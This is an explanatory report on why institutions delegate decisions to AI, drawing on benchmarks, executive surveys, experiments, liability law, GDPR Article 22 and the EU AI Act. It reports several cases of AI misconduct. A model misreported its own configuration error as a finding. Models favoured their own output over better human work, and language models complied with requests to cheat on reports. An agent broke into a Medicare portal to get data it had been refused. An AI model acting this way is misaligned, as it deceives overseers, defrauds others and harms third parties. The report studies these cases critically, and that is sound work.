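AI does less well when judged by the standards of a particular workplace. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do, including planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer.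 It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A second round in November added newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an institution can't assume that an AI choosing between its own plan and an employee's will pick the better one.

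When there is no outcome to check an AI's judgement against, agreement with human experts is an imperfect substitute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the considered preferences of experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. But if a model correctly preferred a proposal that the experts had underrated, the test would count its answer as wrong. A test like this can show that an AI's judgement is worse than the experts', but not that it is better, which is what the argument from unexpected solutions requires.

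### From checkable tasks to open-ended decisions

Success in mathematics may not carry over to running a company or a country, partly because of how developers train the models. A program can check within seconds whether a model's proof is valid or its code works, so the model can practise on millions of such problems, but nobody can give it millions of tax reforms to practise on and reliably judge the results.

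Developers can also use a checker after training, to pick out a correct answer from many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once, and the checker will find the solution. Without a checker, an institution that picked one of the 100 answers at random would have only a 5% chance of being right. The same model can therefore seem much more reliable at mathematics, where answers can be checked, than at strategy, where checking is harder.

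People may also disagree about what a good answer is. A proof is either valid or invalid, but a tax reform that raises both growth and inequality will look like a success to some voters and a failure to others. More intelligence can help predict these effects, but it doesn't settle how much each should count.

The case that AI abilities will carry over from one field to another rests largely on recent trends. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. De Neufville changed position a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), citing the models' solutions to important open problems in mathematics and their much better forecasts. If the same general reasoning lies behind both, further progress in mathematics should bring better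 judgement in other fields too.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results offer some support for this. Claude Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5 when the score was visible, and more than nine times as efficient when it was hidden. The problems were harder for both models without a score. The comparison covers only two models and four problems, all of which still had a right answer.

An institution could also turn parts of an open-ended decision into predictions it can check. A city considering a new bus network could ask an AI to predict the first year's passenger numbers, costs and journey times, then compare the predictions with the results before expanding the network. The comparison would show how well the AI predicts people's travel, but not whether cheaper fares are worth higher taxes.

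Present evidence suggests that AI judgement on open-ended questions is improving but lags behind AI performance on tasks with a clear score. A famous proof is not a good reason to trust the same model with an institution's strategy. Last year's poor results may no longer hold either, since the bots' deficit in forecasting almost disappeared in about a year. Human decision-makers often have no better record, and many institutions have never measured how often their own managers are right.

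### Gambling when the alternative is ruin

A desperate institution may hand decisions to an AI even with very little evidence that the AI is good. According to Sotala, the economist James Miller argued in 2012 that freeing a dangerous AI would be rational for someone close to death or losing a war, if they cared mainly about surviving and preferred a small chance of survival to almost none.

Let s be the chance of success without the AI and p the chance with it. Success is worth V. The AI also has a chance r of causing an extra loss L to the person deciding. The gamble is worthwhile if

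(p − s) × V > r × L

A patient who has a 1% chance of surviving without the AI and a 5% chance with it should take the gamble, because the patient has nothing further to lose. The patient's calculation stays the same even if the AI is very likely to fail or might be dangerous to others. A healthy person has an enormous amount to lose and should refuse.

Companies near bankruptcy can be in a similar position. Suppose an untested AI trading system has a 10% chance of making €100 million and a 90% chance of losing €50 million. On average it loses €35 million, so a healthy company would not use it. But suppose a company already owes €20 million more than it owns, and its owners are not personally liable for its debts.

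| | AI succeeds (10%) | AI fails (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +€80 million | €0 | +€8 million |
| Lenders | +€20 million | −€50 million | −€43 million |
| Together | +€100 million | −€50 million | −€35 million |

The owners gain by letting the AI trade even if they think it will probably fail, because the lenders bear the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Lenders anticipate this and often write limits on risk into their contracts, but no such contract restrains a general who is losing a war or protects the people who would suffer from a dangerous AI.

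Desperation also depends on what people believe. If the patient's real chance of surviving without the AI were 30%, releasing the AI would reduce that chance to 5%. Leaders who think their situation is hopeless can be wrong, and anyone who wants to sell them an AI system has a reason to encourage that belief.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made a milder version of this argument about climate change. At a conference on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024, he predicted that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He said of AI's growing energy demand, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

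Schmidt was defending data centre construction and did not propose handing climate policy to a system that people distrust. His reasoning still resembles Miller's, since it treats the alternative as already lost. But missing a climate target is not like certain death, because every further fraction of a degree of warming does more damage. Suppose unrestrained growth in AI raised the chance of solving the problem from 10% to 15%, and a solution was worth 100. The expected gain would be 5. If the growth also had a 20% chance of causing extra damage of 40, the expected loss would be 8, so the growth would not be worth the risk.

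## Fear of falling behind, imitation and blame

Many institutions keep expanding their use of AI before they have measured any gain from it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant. Even so, 60% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected spending on it to rise in the coming year.

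People were much happier with AI's effect on their own work, and 80% of those who used it in their jobs said it had made them more productive. Both results can be true, because an employee who finishes a report in half the time doesn't increase profit unless the company sells more or pays for fewer hours.

Other surveys found a similar gap. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Of the chief executives surveyed by the accounting firm PwC, 33% reported either lower costs or higher revenue from AI, according to BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026). More than 350 heads of listed companies told the advisory firm Teneo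 that fewer than half of their AI projects had earned back their cost, according to Tech.co's *CEOs Remain ‘All-In’ On AI, Despite Patchy Returns*.

These figures are all executives' and employees' own estimates, and some companies that report no gain may never have tried to measure one. In the McKinsey survey, the 6% with the best results were twice as likely as the others to have a set way of measuring what AI achieved.

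### What executives say drives them

IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries. Of these, 64% said they invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value, because they might otherwise fall behind. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. Many apparently disapprove of haste but feel unable to avoid it. They also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

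Cisco, which sells networking equipment, surveyed 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65% feared that their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. CIO Dive adds that 69% considered AI essential to staying competitive.

*78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (Dataiku, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports a Harris Poll of 900 heads of large companies, in which 65% worried more about investing too much and 35% about investing too little. The wording explains part of the difference, because Dataiku asked about committing to a supplier before a clear winner had emerged. But each sponsor also found the worry that its own products relieve, since Cisco sells the infrastructure that companies need to expand AI and Dataiku sells software for keeping AI under control.

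The best evidence against fear as the main motive comes from Boston Consulting Group, which asked 640 chief executives to pick the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) gives these results:

| Chief executives in | Confident that AI will pay off | Under pressure to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
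| United States | 52% | 23% |
| Europe (four countries) | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

BCG's question allowed only one answer, so it missed anyone who felt pressured but felt more confident than pressured. IBM's question counted anyone who had ever felt the pressure, and it covered technology in general. Together, the results suggest that fear of rivals is common but that few leaders see it as their main reason. Leaders may also prefer to describe themselves as confident, which a survey can't easily detect.

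These surveys are about investment in AI, which is broader than delegation. A bank can buy thousands of chatbot subscriptions without letting a chatbot decide on any loans. But some of the money pays for delegation. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), chief executives estimated that AI already makes a quarter of operational decisions without human intervention.

### Copying when nobody knows what works

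Competitive pressure comes from a rival's real advantage, such as software that lets it charge less. Companies also copy rivals that have no such advantage. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become alike. Some of the pressure to conform comes from laws and powerful customers, and some from professionals who trained in the same schools. Organisations also copy others that seem successful or respectable when their managers don't understand a technology well or can't tell which methods produce results. Copying makes a company look modern and well run, whether or not it improves performance.

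DiMaggio and Powell noted that consulting firms help spread such models. Several of the surveys above come from firms that sell AI or advice about it, and those firms often urge speed. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes in the foreword to the company's 2026 study that AI "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation".

Imitating a rival can be reasonable when evidence is limited, because the rival may know something the imitator doesn't. But even a long series of adoptions may reflect very little knowledge. Suppose banks decide one after another whether to adopt a lending system that has an even chance of being worth having. Each bank runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and each can see earlier banks' decisions but not their trial results.

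If the first two banks adopt, the third can infer that both had good trials. Even if its own trial goes badly, the evidence is still two to one in favour, so it adopts too. Every later bank is in the same position, so a hundred banks end up using the system on the evidence of two trials. Economists call this an informational cascade.

Even if the system is worthless, there is about a 31% chance that the banks will end up adopting it this way. If 99 banks published their trial results instead, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In practice, companies announce that they use AI far more readily than they publish failed trials. Fortune reports that 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on calls with investors.

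### Failing in company

A manager may follow other managers even without learning anything from them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, 1990) models managers who care about their reputation. Good managers in the model tend to reach the same conclusion because they all have some accurate information, while bad managers are guessing. When several managers make the same mistake, investors may conclude that all of them were competent but unlucky. A manager who makes a different mistake looks like a bad one. A manager can therefore do best by copying a colleague and ignoring contrary evidence.

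Suppose a manager thinks an AI system that rivals are adopting has a 30% chance of success. The manager would get 1 unit of blame for adopting it if it fails, because rivals will have failed too, and 10 units for waiting if it succeeds. The average blame is 0.7 for adopting (70% of 1) and 3 for waiting (30% of 10), so the manager adopts. With these amounts of blame, adopting would be the safer choice for any chance of success above about 9%.

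The manager's decision is sound for their career but can be a bad investment for the company. If the system costs €100 million and success would bring in €200 million, the company would lose €40 million on average.

Imitation can also keep institutions from adopting AI systems. If no rival is adopting one, a manager whose system fails has failed alone, and the penalty might be 8. The penalty for missing a success that everybody else also missed might be only 1.

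| Manager's expected blame | Adopt | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals adopt | 0.7 | 3 |
| Rivals wait | 5.6 | 0.3 |

The system has a 30% chance of working in both rows, but the manager adopts it in one and waits in the other. An industry could therefore go from waiting to adopting without any new evidence about the technology, because managers began to expect others to adopt it.

Some survey evidence suggests that chief executives risk being blamed for missing out on AI. Half of the chief executives BCG surveyed believed that their job depended on getting AI right. More than half of the executives below that level thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy lost market share to competitors, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026).

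The example's assumption that the manager loses only one unit by failing along with everyone else is harder to defend. The manager would wait if that loss were more than about 4.3 units. In Dataiku's poll, 80% of chief executives said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed. The poll doesn't settle whether the loss is that large, since executives may expect to lose their jobs only if AI fails at their company and succeeds elsewhere.

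Blame may also fall on someone other than the person who wanted the system. *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (Virtualization Review, 2025) reports an earlier Dataiku survey of data leaders, in which 56% said the heads of information and data were most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI, but only 46% said they were most likely to get the credit for gains. A chief executive who expects the head of information to be blamed for a failure has less reason to be careful.

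### Who answers for the machine's decision

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky observe in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that officials already protect themselves with procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one is to blame. Once an AI system is running, it could protect them even better, because an official who follows it can blame the machine for a mistake, while one who wrongly overrides it will be blamed personally.

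Suppose a loan officer is 80% sure that the software has wrongly refused an applicant. The officer would get 1 unit of blame for following a bad recommendation and 10 for overriding a good one. Following the recommendation would therefore bring 0.8 units of blame on average and overriding it would bring 2, so the officer lets the refusal stand. The officer would need to be about 91% sure of an error before correcting it. Even if the bank gave the officer plenty of time and every right to overrule the software, real authority would still pass to the software.

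The operator isn't always protected from blame, though, and may instead become a "moral crumple zone", as Passi and Singh warned. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term, comparing the operator to the front of a car that absorbs a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that blaming the pilots overlooks how automation had changed their job, leaving them little practice at flying by hand before it suddenly returned control to them.

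Within the same institution, the executive who bought the lending software can deflect blame by pointing out that every large bank uses it, while the loan officer whose name is on the refusal letter may be blamed instead. Fear of blame can therefore give executives a reason to delegate decisions to AI while keeping a human reviewer who has formal authority but little real control.

Fear of blame can also slow delegation. In Dataiku's survey, 80% of data leaders considered an accurate AI decision that nobody can explain riskier than a wrong one that somebody can explain. The accurate decision is better for an applicant, but a manager facing a regulator or a journalist may prefer the one they can explain.

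### Getting a machine to cheat

Delegation can also keep people from blaming themselves. A manager who would not tell an employee to deceive customers might tell an AI system to maximise profit and not ask how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments.

In the basic task, people saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program. People who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways.

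| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| People reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Program, with a rule for what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Program, with a choice of honest or dishonest examples to learn from | about 50% |
| Program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

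The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose the middle may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. But the researchers also measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones, and their main findings held by that measure too. The drop from 95% to 75% doesn't depend on the dial, because people who wrote rules had to spell out each false report.

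Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. In the die task, participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. The second task was to report earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

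The agents' behavior differed far more than the instructions they received. When someone asked for outright cheating, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An institution that replaces its staff with such models loses employees who might have refused to cheat.

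A warning helped if it was specific enough. Telling the models that they were not permitted to misreport the die worked best, especially when this came at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness did much less for three of the four models. A company would therefore have to anticipate each kind of cheating, and a manager who benefits from vagueness has little reason to do so.

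The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which developers have since replaced, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The finding about people depends less on the model, since the programs in the first two experiments were very simple. The stakes in the die task were at most 60 cents, and participants had no colleagues, auditors or customers. Large companies have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if caught, and software may keep a better record of instructions than a spoken conversation would.

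People use human intermediaries in a similar way. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who had to appoint someone to share out money tended to pick whoever would give away the least. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 study which cites this result, found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group loses out if its members contribute too little to a common fund. Delegation may therefore encourage selfishness when one person can gain by lying, and cooperation when people have to commit to a plan that protects everybody.

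### Paying to learn early

Adopting AI before it has shown a profit can also be sound business. Suppose a company can test a system for €1 million. Rolling it out would cost another €10 million, and there is a 30% chance that it works and brings in €30 million. Rolling it out without a test would lose €1 million on average. Testing first and continuing only if the test succeeds would gain €5 million on average.

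If a hundred companies ran such tests, about 70 would report no gain, yet all of them would have been right to run the test. McKinsey's 37% could describe an economy like this one. But the argument holds only if companies stop when a test fails, because a company that rolled the system out whatever the result would lose €2 million on average.

Many companies don't seem to stop AI projects that fail to deliver. Between April and June 2026, IBM surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI and classed some of their companies as high-impact. In that group, 96% said they stop or cut such projects, compared with only 46% of the others, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. When BCG asked companies what they would do if AI brought no financial benefit within a year, only 6% planned to pull back.

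A year may be too short for the gains to appear. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Paul David described a similar delay with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories gained little while they used electric motors to drive machinery laid out for steam power. The large gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the work.

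Companies that are doing well with AI resemble those later factories. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's best performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. The best performers included only 92 respondents, though, and well-run companies might have prospered anyway. In another survey of executives, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, the share seeing high or significant business value from AI rose from 46% to 54%. "Business value" is a looser test than profit, but the rise is what one would expect if the benefits were coming.

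This explanation can excuse almost any disappointing result. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives in IBM's survey expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In 2026, 10% said it was, and nearly three-quarters expected it to be by 2030. The comparison is rough because IBM had changed its question from generative AI to AI agents. McKinsey's respondents were also too early about jobs, with 32% expecting AI to shrink their workforce within a year and 14% later reporting that it had.

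Learning early is also a better reason to test AI than to let it make decisions. A bank could run lending software alongside its loan officers for a year and learn a lot about how well the software assesses borrowers, while the officers still made every decision. But the bank would have to pay for both the software and the officers, and it would save no money until it let the software decide.

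## What holds institutions back

Many institutions now let AI agents make some important decisions. The consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organisations and sign contracts at 19%.

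Far fewer organisations had the means to control their agents. EY found that only 6% could monitor agents, detect faults and recover from them across most or all of the agents they used. About two-thirds said they could stop an agent or cut off its access immediately.

### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of managers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers American wholesalers, retailers and construction firms. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a poll of readers and panel members by the technology site VentureBeat. In 2024, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also asked financial firms about each of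 their uses of AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 managers | Managers whose team's AI can act without routine review or finish whole processes alone | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 leaders | Organisations where agents may make or approve material decisions | 41% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | Organisations where some agents already change live software without human review | 27% |
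| British regulators | 118 financial firms | Uses of AI that are fully autonomous | 2% |
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives | Companies that fully allow agents to act alone | 0% |

The regulators counted uses of AI while EY counted organisations, which could explain much of the gap between 2% and 41%. If each use has a 2% chance of being fully autonomous, an organisation with 26 separate uses has a 41% chance of having at least one fully autonomous use. The British figures also predate most AI agents.

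The questions differed in other ways. A company where one agent approves large refunds could truthfully tell EY that its agents approve material decisions, even if people decide everything else. Vanson Bourne included software that automates routine office processes, some of which companies used long before AI agents existed. PYMNTS found that every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. If its 60 respondents were split evenly among the three trades, the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval would be one company.

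Sponsors have interests too. EY sells advice on controlling AI, so it benefits if leaders worry that their controls are weak. But survey results don't always suit the sponsor. The software company Workato and Amazon's cloud business paid for a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, in which only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core processes (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR*).

VentureBeat's polls seem to show companies becoming more cautious. In July 2026, 75% of organisations that use autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live software without human review or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56%, including 32% that already allowed it. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

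But different people answered each month, and they chose to take part. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Few companies adopt new tools that quickly, so the August respondents may have come from different kinds of companies. Plumb notes that the fall also appeared among people with the final say on buying AI, which rules out differences in buying authority as the explanation, but not other differences between the groups.

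A company can give its staff a way to stop an AI system without assigning anyone to watch it. This could reconcile two EY polls that seem to conflict. In one, 89% of senior leaders thought built-in human intervention would always be crucial. In a later American poll, 85% of those whose companies used agents said that some systems worked without real-time human involvement.

### Errors and incidents

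In EY's survey of 1,754 leaders, 99% said their organisation had seen an agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed someone to step in. EY didn't ask how serious these were, so a duplicated e-mail may count the same as a wrong payment. More than half named reliability or judgement as one of the three main barriers to using agents. Testing doesn't remove the problem. In VentureBeat's August poll, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said something had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

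Better controls can make an institution delegate more, because a company that can catch and undo a bad payment has less reason to approve each one in advance. Among the 6% of organisations with full controls, 54% would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. But the 6% is only about 105 organisations, and bolder companies may have invested more in controls to begin with.

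An incident can put pressure on people who had no part in the decision to delegate, as happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

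OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the warning to an e-mail address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the e-mail was sent.

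In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called an OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare unacceptable and raised it in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

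Services Australia had to investigate and repair its systems because of a decision made at OpenAI, although it had not delegated anything to this agent. The breach was therefore an externality, and the pressure on OpenAI came mainly from a government. That pressure came late, and there might have been none if OpenAI had not searched its old records.

As agents become more reliable, their owners see fewer failures and can underestimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent approves 1,000 payments a year, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a mistake that costs €50 million. The company would lose an average of €5 million a year, but it has a 61% chance of going five years without such a mistake. By then, a manager may well have decided that human approval is a waste of money.

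Public pressure for new laws could grow even as managers become less careful, because people hear about the number of incidents and not the rate. If errors become ten times rarer while institutions delegate a hundred times as many decisions, there will be ten times as many incidents in the news.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes an institution pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. In the break-even rule for loans, it raises b, the share of the damage that the bank bears.

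Courts have not let companies blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. When the passenger took the case to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, including interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

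Few people will go to a tribunal over C$800. If only one wronged customer in 50 claims and wins full compensation, b is 0.02, however clear the law is. Class actions help, but the MiDAS case shows that they may cover only a small part of the harm.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software can't claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

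The cost of liability falls as AI becomes more reliable, and it should, because there is less harm to pay for. Liability works badly for disasters, though, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth €50 million takes a risk that causes €1 billion of damage, it bears at most 5% of the loss.

Insurance could fill that gap, and insurers could give companies a reason to take care by charging more for careless delegation. But insurers need to know how often systems fail, and they need the failures to be mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs €1 million. On average, the insurer pays €10 million a year. If the errors are independent, it pays more than €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and any error hits all of them at once, it pays nothing in 99 years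 out of 100 and €1 billion in the other.

Some insurers have protected themselves by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. A company without cover bears more of its own risk, which should make it more cautious if its managers know about the exclusion. Better AI would make ordinary errors cheaper to insure, but insurers would still face the risk of all their customers' systems failing at once.

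### The right to a human decision

Liability puts a price on bad decisions, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts who or what may make them. It contains the right at issue in the SCHUFA case, which covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
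- A law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If an institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't prohibit automated lending. A bank can let software decide if its customers consent and a person reviews the decision when an applicant asks. If 2% of applicants ask, the bank pays for 2% of the human reviews it used to do.

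The contract exception is the most disputed. If a loan officer could make the decision, it is hard to argue that software is "necessary". The European Commission has proposed allowing automation under this exception even when a person could decide. The proposal would also rewrite the article, now framed as a right, as a list of conditions for allowing automation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes both changes, and its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) sets the old and new wording side by side. In an earlier paper, EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

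The existing Article 22 applies until the EU's member states and the European Parliament agree on the change. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

Britain has already loosened its version to allow most significant automated decisions if the institution offers similar safeguards. Under the relevant part of the statute, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

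The right under Article 22 is the same whether the software errs once in ten decisions or once in a million, so better AI doesn't weaken it directly. But better AI makes careful review seem less worthwhile, and because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an institution can try to avoid it cheaply by adding a brief human review. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and a bank refuses a million applications. Spending ten minutes on each would cost $5 million, while spending ten seconds would cost about $83,000, and the bank could still say that a person made every decision.

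European data protection authorities say that a token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice took a similar view in the SCHUFA case. But to enforce this, a regulator has to find out what the reviewer did in a review that may have lasted only ten seconds.

### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by regulating how companies build AI systems. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or decides on public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

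- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision, so a bank could comply with a human on the loop. The Act requires more only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

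Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Only one of the standards had come out by October 2026.

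The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

Other critics doubt that the duties will work. A developer can warn users about automation bias in a manual, but the bank decides how long an officer has for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. The Act does separately require institutions that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can easily check whether a stop button exists, but would have to run an experiment to find out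 whether anyone would press it in time.

Ben Green made the broadest case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, because everyone assumes that a human will catch the errors, the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and can increase the delegation they were meant to limit.

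Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case. Under this proposal, a welfare agency would have had to test its reviewers on known errors before sending any debt notices.

The tests of approval fatigue support Green's first point, at least for people who approve long streams of requests. The second point depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer is better than none, and the person affected has someone to argue with. But if the promise of human review persuaded a minister to approve the system, the rule has done harm. Better AI makes this worse, because reviewers' attention fades as errors become rarer.

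### Staff and customers

Employees could hold back delegation by refusing to cooperate, but many are already delegating. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% of managers believed their staff used AI output without checking it, and 31% reported the use of unapproved tools. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading business information to an AI app and said "blocking access doesn't work".

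Some resistance comes from the managers who would have to supervise the agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Workers are Eager to Adopt Agentic AI but Concerns Remain* (2025) reports an American survey in which 53% of managers worried they might not be good at supervising teams that use AI, and 82% thought managing agents would make their job harder. Training could ease these worries, but it could also leave managers confident about supervising agents they still can't check.

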